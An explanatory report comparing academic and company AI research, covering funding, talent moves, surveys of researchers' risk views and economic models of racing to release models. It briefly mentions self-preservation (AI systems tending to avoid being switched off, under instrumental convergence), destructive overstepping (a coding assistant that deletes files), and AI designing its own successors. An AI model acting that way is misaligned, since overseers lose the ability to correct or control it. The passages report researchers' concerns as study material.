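# Academic AI researchers' concerns and companies' profit incentives in deploying generative models

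## How did AI research come to depend on companies?

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or code after training on very large collections of examples. The most familiar are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers in universities and companies both study these models, often with the same methods, but their employers reward different things. A university promotes researchers for their publications and citations, and may eventually grant them tenure, a post they can usually keep until retirement. A company needs revenue, market share and investors, who expect both revenue and market share to grow.

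Fourteen researchers wrote the paper that introduced Meta's first Llama model in February 2023. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* that the model "took the AI world by storm". For an academic, a paper with that reception could be enough to earn tenure. People who follow Meta as a business compared Llama with its competitors. In August 2025 a commentator told Fortune (2025) of "some concern" about the company, because models from OpenAI, xAI and Google kept improving while Llama had "seemingly stalled".

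Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, defines the two main phases of training a model. In pre-training, the model learns broad patterns from large, general datasets. Its developers then refine it for particular tasks and adjust its behaviour, which is called post-training. Deployment means making the model available to users or customers, either as a finished product or through a programming interface (an API) that lets other businesses build the model into their own software.

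Pre-deployment research examines a model under laboratory conditions, before or apart from its use by real people. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers or users intend. Post-deployment research examines what the model does once people and businesses rely on it. The two can produce quite different results, for reasons that Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) give in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. A model's output varies with the wording and context of a request, and some effects build up only through repeated use. Products also add search tools, document retrieval and filters that a laboratory evaluation may leave out. Businesses that use the model through an API may get it without many of the safeguards in the developer's own app, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how well these businesses install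 their own.

### Computing power, data and money

For decades, academia and industry had fairly distinct roles in AI, with academics doing more of the basic research and teaching and companies working on applications they could sell. An expert panel convened at Stanford described their roles this way in 2021, in AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be*, and added that the distinction had already eroded. The ideas behind generative AI first appeared in universities, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

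The standard measurement of the shift is a 2023 study in the journal Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They examined the inputs to AI research (computing power, data and skilled people) and its outputs, and found industry pulling ahead on both. Their later article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, gives the main figures. Industry built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, companies held the leading result, alone or with universities, 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% by 2022. The first comparison somewhat favors industry, since larger models take more money to build. The benchmark figures are stronger evidence of industry's lead, though they credit joint work to companies.

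Much of the dependence comes from the need for computing power. In 2021 the average industry model for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, was 29 times as large as the average academic one. On Canada's national research platform, academics' demand for graphics processing units, the chips used to train models, rose 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of that demand. The AI100 panel cited a language-processing project that trained nearly 4,800 models at an estimated cost of $103,000 to $350,000, which it judged most academics could not afford. Meta, by contrast, planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Goldman.

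Companies' lead in computing power also tends to reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which better models attract customers, whose payments finance the next round of chips and data centres. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and few university budgets grow that fast. Academics without industrial-scale computing can still study smaller models, efficient methods and particular applications, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge what a company reports about its most capable system.

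Clever use of data can make up part of the difference. Stanford HAI's report says that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). "Close" slightly overstates the result, since Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition charted in the report, while Grok 4 scored 92.7%.

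Companies collect data as a by-product of business. Ahmed and his co-authors note in the Brookings article that WhatsApp users alone sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* offers a less flattering explanation, that companies used other people's intellectual property in ways no serious university would permit.

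Public funding for AI has been far below private spending. US federal agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on a single laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019. This gap matters more in AI than in fields where universities can make the basic discoveries cheaply and leave the expensive development to firms. In *Study*, Eastwood's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Thompson gave the example of pharmaceuticals, where academics identify drug targets at reasonable cost and companies pay for the clinical trials. Basic research and commercial development are harder to separate in AI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, as basic research in 2017, and companies put it into their models almost at once. Anyone who wants to improve a large model generally has to start from the whole model, which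 a company owns.

Thompson does not object to the companies' success. He told Eastwood that industry research brings cheaper and better products, and academics everywhere use PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Meta and Google developed and gave away. He and Ahmed worry about work that serves the public but earns little, such as research on public health or audits of commercial models for bias.

### Where the researchers went

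In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry. By 2020 nearly 70% did, compared with roughly 30% to 40% in the life sciences. Ahmed and his co-authors also found that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. That rise started from a low base. The AI100 panel cites a count of 131 AI faculty who left for industry between 2004 and 2018, about nine a year. The count lists another 90 who kept a reduced academic post.

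Industry's share of new PhDs has since fallen, at least for now. It peaked at 77% in 2022 and was down to 65% in 2024, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies hired slightly more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022 (288, up from 280), but the number entering academic jobs rose much more, from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that the figures cast doubt on the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

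Established researchers, unlike beginners, seem to be moving from universities to companies, though the evidence on them is more recent but patchier. An article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), summarises a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research that followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Those under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as those over 40, and some 70% of the people who moved were still in companies five years later. Annual pay for the top 1% of company researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

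Money is only part of what draws academics to companies. According to the same article, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because safety research on the most capable models needs data, computing power and budgets on a company's scale. As her case shows, academics who leave for companies have not necessarily lost interest in the risks.

Several more professors left in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave, according to 张 (Zhang Yaqi) in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on such leave to stay in industry. AI companies now attract faculty outside computer science too. Sarah Soule, the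 dean of Stanford's business school, says she worries about losing faculty to these companies, which can offer computing power, data and the prospect of a stock-market listing, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

### What each side produces now

Companies now build nearly all notable AI models. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, collaborations between the two produced five, and two came from elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list is incomplete, but a different selection would hardly close so large a gap. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which outsiders would need to repeat the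 work.

Academics wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and industry wrote 11.5%. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as industry's share of notable models grew. Companies may now be publishing less of their best work, but Stanford HAI does not give a cause for the drop, and recent papers are still gathering citations.

These counts cover all of AI, including much work on computer vision and pattern recognition that has little to do with chatbots. Companies have far more influence within generative AI. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six leading US universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities published more than twice as many papers (3,578 against 1,527), but the companies' papers drew more citations (119,845 against 78,858), or about 78 per paper compared with 22 for the universities.

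### From open research to products

For a time, a researcher could join a company and keep working much like a professor. Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, in 2013, with a mission of "open research for the benefit of all". One former member told Goldman that people could pitch a project in robotics or computer vision to a manager "and just do it".

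OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Meta looked far behind. FAIR produced the first two Llama models in response. Meta gave later versions to a product organisation, and in January 2024 it put FAIR and its generative AI product team into a single group. More than half of the original Llama authors had left within six months of their paper, many of them after an internal fight over computing resources. In a June 2025 memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg announced a new "superintelligence" division that would include both the company's product teams and FAIR.

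Other companies made similar moves. Google merged its two AI research organisations into Google DeepMind, which Goldman describes as more focused on the Gemini models than on foundational research. In 2023 Google also began holding back AI papers until it had used their findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Around the same time, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. His stated reason was the danger of very powerful AI, though secrecy also benefits a company with competitors.

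People disagree about how far FAIR declined. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, some of them anonymous, and people who have left a laboratory may judge it more harshly than those who stayed. Meta said that it remained strongly committed to FAIR. LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called the change "a new beginning" that freed FAIR for long-term work. Some former staff thought a turn to products was natural or even welcome. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, argued that companies wanting fundamental research should fund universities without conditions and keep their own laboratories close to the product teams. The reorganisations are not in doubt, and each brought researchers closer to the people responsible for products.

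### Who counts as an academic?

"Academic" here means a researcher whose main post is at a university when they do the work in question. A doctoral student on a summer internship at a company is still an academic, but a professor on leave at Google DeepMind is a company researcher until the leave ends.

Some professors also work part-time for companies, and others start their own. Academics at Carnegie Mellon built the language-learning service Duolingo, which went public in 2021 at a valuation of $5 billion. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that papers with authors from both academia and industry became much more common at leading conferences after about 2010, though their share has since drifted down. Carnegie Mellon is the only US university among the ten academic institutions with the most papers in that analysis, and most of the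 others are Chinese. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which covers AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found less collaboration between academia and industry than expected and a deepening divide.

Because universities and companies share papers and researchers, the statistics depend on how papers are counted. Ahmed and his co-authors counted every paper with at least one company author, and put industry's share of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 at 38%. The AI100 panel split each paper among its authors, and put industry's share at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, at 21% in the same year. Strauss and colleagues also split papers, but they allow each author only one institution, so they count a professor who also works for Google as either academic or industry.

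## What do academic researchers worry about, and do company researchers disagree?

AI researchers have worries about the technology, but most think it will do at least as much good as harm. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 of them and found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 poll.

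The survey team, at University College London (UCL), started from 43,325 AI papers posted to a public online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of the papers' authors and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4.3%, because the team kept only completed answers from people who had ticked a consent box. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or government. Low response rates are normal for this kind of survey (a comparable one got 8%), but people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

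### What researchers name first

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, with some answers in two or three. Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or other members of the public, was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%, and profit-driven development for 3.2%. About 1% worried that progress would stall.

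These percentages depend a good deal on how the team defined its categories. One answer under "misuse" described a powerful tool in the wrong hands, which could as easily have counted as malicious use. Fears about advanced AI are split among existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These five categories total at most 12%, and probably less, since one answer could count in several. Complaints about companies are also split among profit, concentrated power (3.9%) and the behaviour of large technology companies (2.1%), and one respondent listed under malicious use blamed "profit-hungry corporations" along with armed forces and bad actors.

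A question about people's top worry also cannot measure how likely they think the other risks are. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation, and who also sees a 10% chance that it will kill everyone, can name only one of these worries. The choice depends on how they weigh likelihood against severity, and perhaps on what they work on, and the other worry goes unrecorded. In the UCL survey, for example, only 3.2% named profit-driven development as their top worry, but a majority agreed, when asked directly, that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

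Researchers' answers on extinction also depend on the question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Someone who answers 5% can still name misinformation as their top worry, so the two surveys do not contradict each other. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team wrote "our survey suggests not", but that conclusion is stronger than the 3.4% figure supports.

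The UCL team objects that the AI Impacts survey asked researchers for forecasts as though knowing how to build a model gave them special knowledge of the future. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. The 5% figure is poor evidence about the chance of extinction, since nobody has a track record of predicting such things, but it is decent evidence that many researchers do not treat the chance as zero.

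### How company researchers compare

Academic and industry researchers in the UCL survey had similar views on training models with other people's work. Among academics, 47% thought AI companies should train only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 43% of industry researchers, a difference small enough to be chance. Many company researchers apparently disapprove of training without that permission, a practice their industry has relied on. Only a quarter of all respondents would let companies train on anything publicly available.

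Company researchers were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand those risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Company researchers' top worries differed only slightly from academics'. About 7% named hype, compared with 4% of academics, and 9% named jobs, compared with 7%. Virtually none named harm to the environment, compared with 2% of academics. The result on hype is a little surprising, since companies gain from excitement about AI. Perhaps researchers notice exaggeration sooner because they have to build what their companies' marketing promises.

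University and company experts disagree more about the companies themselves. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

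Pew recruited its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and did not weight the answers, so the figures describe only the people who replied. The question also covered US companies in general, and an expert could trust a hospital software firm while distrusting OpenAI. Even so, the 21-point gap between academic and company experts is too large to put down to wording. People inside companies may know of safeguards that outsiders cannot see. They may also be defending their employers, or people who distrust these companies may have declined to work there. Pew's data cannot separate these explanations. Even among company experts, about four in ten lacked confidence in companies like their own.

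Pew found many other worries that experts in general share. About 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% about biased decisions. Another question found that 56% worried more about the US government regulating AI too little than too much.

A smaller survey suggests that a researcher's speciality matters more than their employer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with several statements, including that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On that statement, academics averaged 3.27, industry researchers and engineers 3.57, and AI safety researchers 1.57. The survey included at most 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.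 The difference between industry and academia could easily be noise. The gap between safety researchers and the other groups is less likely to be noise, but people who choose to study catastrophic risk are likely to take it seriously anyway.

### Are frontier companies more worried than universities?

"Industry" in these surveys covers everyone from start-up engineers to banks' data scientists. The few people who build the most capable models may think differently, and there is some evidence that they worry more than academics about one risk.

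Some researchers worry that AI systems could automate AI research and help design their own successors, which would be even better at designing the next ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Every participant at a frontier company had thought about such scenarios and said they regularly discussed them at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics often said they had thought little about the matter, and they were more likely to believe that automating research would require conceptual breakthroughs.

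The participants offered several explanations for the divide. One former company scientist said that people inside had watched models improve for years while confident objections to further progress "just turned out to be false". Academics described a culture in which criticism is rewarded, people remember the many broken promises about AI, and a researcher who brings up runaway self-improvement may look like a crank. A company scientist suspected that academics also feared for their funding. More sceptical participants replied that companies answer to investors, so they have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would widen the divide even if working at a company didn't change anyone's mind.

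Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 agreed, about one in seven. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and eight through conference workshops, several of them on closely related topics. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. All these routes favour people already interested in the subject, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The comparison between employers rests on seven current frontier-company researchers and nine academics, five of whom were doctoral students. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, and the team used Claude, made by one of the companies whose staff they interviewed, to sort participants' positions on the main questions.

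Researchers' views did not always depend on whether they worked at a university or a company. One scientist at a frontier company expected change to be gradual and visible, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The interviews are valuable for the reasons people gave, but they are a weak measure of how much the two groups disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts gives better evidence of how much academic and company researchers disagree. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff from frontier companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups' forecasts of AI's progress and effects, and found that the differences were small and rarely statistically significant. This counts against a general split between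 companies and universities, but the comparison could have missed a distinct view among frontier-company staff, who were only part of the industry group.

The larger gap was between the experts and the heads of the companies. Leading executives predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel's average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like the "rapid progress" scenario, the one closest to those predictions, and a 28% chance that progress would level off near its 2025 state.

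### What has changed since 2024?

The UCL and Pew surveys are more than two years old, and AI models have improved greatly since then. Newer studies used different questions and respondents, so they cannot show exactly how opinion has changed, but they give a more current list of priorities.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise. The experts judged how much harm 24 kinds of risk might cause over the following five years, distributing 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

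Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, the experts rated five risks highest in expected severity: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems for economic or strategic advantage. This closely resembles the concern about profit that only 3.2% of UCL respondents had named first. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 17% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, falling to 7% if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, one of the largest improvements for any risk. For dangerous capabilities, the chance fell from 21.5% to 12%.

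When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Deliberate misuse and false information were near the top in both 2024 and 2025. Catastrophic risks may have been prominent in the Delphi study as much because of who took part as because of when it was done. Saeri and colleagues looked for people who specialise in AI's harms, and some participants volunteered through a public form. As they acknowledge, such people may worry more than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters would. The ratings were also published only in aggregate, so they don't show whether company and university experts disagreed.

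The experts gave the greatest responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the wider public to be the most exposed. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents had also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on an April and May 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of the first questions it had asked its panel. The experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a modest change for nine months of fast progress. In the same survey, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete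 software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

A later survey of the panel, in May and June 2026, covered major harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They put it at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Experts' concern about catastrophe seems to depend largely on how fast they expect AI to improve.

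Company employees have also become more outspoken. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

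These statements prove that some people at every level of seniority inside the companies are seriously worried, but they can't show how common that worry is, because people choose whether to sign a petition. This petition also asks for the means to slow down, which is a much weaker request than slowing down now. Support also varied by company. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

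By November 2026, a new survey of AI researchers had found more than half in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This result is not comparable with the 3.4% from 2024, because the UCL question let researchers choose only one concern, whereas those who want a slower pace may be worried about jobs, misinformation or extinction. Comparing academics directly with frontier-company staff would require asking a proper sample of both groups the same questions. AIWI, which studies how employees raise concerns about AI, has invited staff at six frontier companies to take an anonymous survey, but it will not compare the companies with one another.

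### Present harms or catastrophic risk?

Researchers also disagree about which harms deserve attention first. Some want to concentrate on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and misinformation. Others put the risk of catastrophe first, including the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems.

One argument for focusing on present harms is that researchers can study them. They can find the people a biased hiring system has rejected, measure the damage and check whether a remedy works, which they cannot do for a superintelligent system that does not exist. Present harms also affect some people more than others, and those who are unaffected can most easily wait for a remedy. A large majority of the UCL respondents worried that AI would hurt some members of the public more than others. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers should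 work on problems the public already recognises instead of speculating about future ones. They also advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in assessing a technology, which would include company leaders who describe their own products as potentially world-ending.

Some critics add that concern about extinction takes attention from everything else. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its backers have supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. The critics suspect that the funding influenced how the survey's questions were framed. A funder's interests may well affect which questions a survey includes, though the researchers who answered gave their own estimates.

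Those who put catastrophe first reply that extinction would be irreversible, whereas a company can correct a biased model and compensate the people it harmed. Even a small probability of extinction therefore matters a great deal. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts, on average, to about 80 million deaths, and the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance at 5%. Safeguards also take years to develop, so work on them has to begin while the danger is still uncertain. In May 2023, many of the field's leading scientists signed a statement calling for extinction risk from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

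The calculation is only as reliable as its probability estimate, because multiplying even a poorly supported probability by the whole of humanity gives a result that looks urgent. Such estimates are unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, gave a median probability of 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. Still, neither figure is negligible for an event on that scale, and no one can provide firm evidence in advance for something that has never happened.

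In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find where opposing arguments conflicted. On existential risk, the conflicts were mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree sharply about this risk, but both regard extinction as unacceptable and they agree on what present systems can do. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures appearing as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks a system that can rewrite itself would have to stay free of dangerous errors forever, which no complex software has managed.

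Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed over what counts as a real human relationship. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and they may not share all their reasons. But if the disagreement about catastrophe is mostly about facts and forecasts, evidence could in principle narrow it, such as data on how quickly AI is taking over AI research.

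Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the disagreement. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned respondents knew least about such ideas. Field thinks better explanations would help, but it is just as possible that people who find the subject implausible don't bother to learn its terms.

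Both sides include university and company researchers, and many researchers take neither side. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. In a third survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level general intelligence.

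## When does profit reward a release that does harm?

People at AI companies can share academics' worries and still release a model too early, because some of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company and is not reflected in the product's price. Economists call this harm an external cost. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails to a pensioner, the company that built the chatbot loses nothing unless the pensioner sues, customers leave or a regulator intervenes.

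Suppose a company can release a model now or spend six more months fixing it. Releasing it now would earn the company an extra $100 million, including $60 million taken from rivals, but would also do $150 million of harm to other people that the delay would prevent. The company bears a share s of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. It gains from early release if its share of the harm is less than $100 million, which means s is below two-thirds.

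Only 40 of the company's 100 counts as a gain to society, because the other 60 is taken from rivals, who lose the same amount. Having the model six months sooner is also worth more to users than they pay for it. If U is the difference, early release is good for society only when 40 + U exceeds 150.

With s at 0.5 and U at 20, the company gains 25 by releasing early and society loses 90. Critics of the industry usually have a case like this in mind. But suppose s is 0.8 and U is 120. Releasing early would then earn the company 100 but make it bear 120 of harm, so it waits, even though early release would leave society 10 better off. Incentives can therefore produce too much caution as well as too little. Making the company pay for all the harm would not help in the second case, because the company still could not collect the benefit to users.

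A company can also release too early because it underestimates the harm. This would happen if it had to pay for all the harm but expected only 80 of it instead of 150. Better research could correct that mistake, but research alone does little when a company knows about the harm and expects to pay for very little of it.

### Adding a rival

If the company has a rival in the same position, and each bears 40% of the harm from its own release, each company's share is 60. If only one releases early, it earns 100 and bears 60, so it gains 40, while the other loses 60 in sales. If both release early, the sales they take from each other cancel out, so each earns 40, bears 60 and ends up 20 worse off than if both had waited.

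| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −60, B: +40 |
| **A releases early** | A: +40, B: −60 | A: −20, B: −20 |

Company A does better by releasing early whatever B does. If B waits, A gains 40 instead of nothing, and if B releases early, A loses 20 instead of 60. B faces the same choice, so both release early and lose 20 each, although neither would lose anything if both waited.

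With these numbers, the companies are in this trap when s is between about 27% and 67%. Above that range, neither wants to release early. Below it, both profit even if both release early, so they have no reason to agree on a delay, and outsiders bear most of the harm.

Anthropic's position fits the middle of the range. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the company's S-1, the registration statement a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company might take this position because it sincerely wanted a general slowdown, or because it expected no agreement and wanted to carry on.

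Rivalry can also give a company reasons to hold a model back. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Twelve people said that a release would help competitors, and ten said that scarce computing power would earn more if used inside the company. Ten mentioned financial pressure to release. A model kept internal can still do harm, because the company uses it and outsiders know less about it.

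### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams compete to build a very powerful AI system and only the first to finish counts. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety p between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − p, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster.

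A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n equally careful teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth pe to it, so it expects to gain εpe/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its system is now more likely to fail, for an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the loss, which gives p = µ/(en). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

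When µ (the importance of skill) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80%. Lowering enmity to 0.5 removes the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five. Raising µ also makes the race safer, because teams gain little by cutting corners when skill matters more.

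Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because less capable teams take more risks and one of them sometimes wins. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. When µ and e are low, the risk can instead be higher if each team knows only its own capability. In that private case, adding teams can reduce the danger when µ is high, since a weak team is then less likely to win.

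Frontier companies publish benchmark scores and can try one another's products, so their situation is closer to public information than to ignorance, though they can still hide unreleased systems. In the model, teams skimp on safety even though a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, so companies can behave dangerously even if they care about harm.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Real companies release many AI models and can keep selling after a rival overtakes them, so losing one round hurts them much less than it does in the paper's model. The model also leaves out customers, courts and governments. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Where that is true, precautions can raise a team's score as well as lower it, and the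 pressure to skip them is weaker. The objection probably applies more to a coding assistant that deletes files than to one that also helps criminals, because the criminals' victims are not the ones paying for the assistant.

### What each kind of revenue rewards

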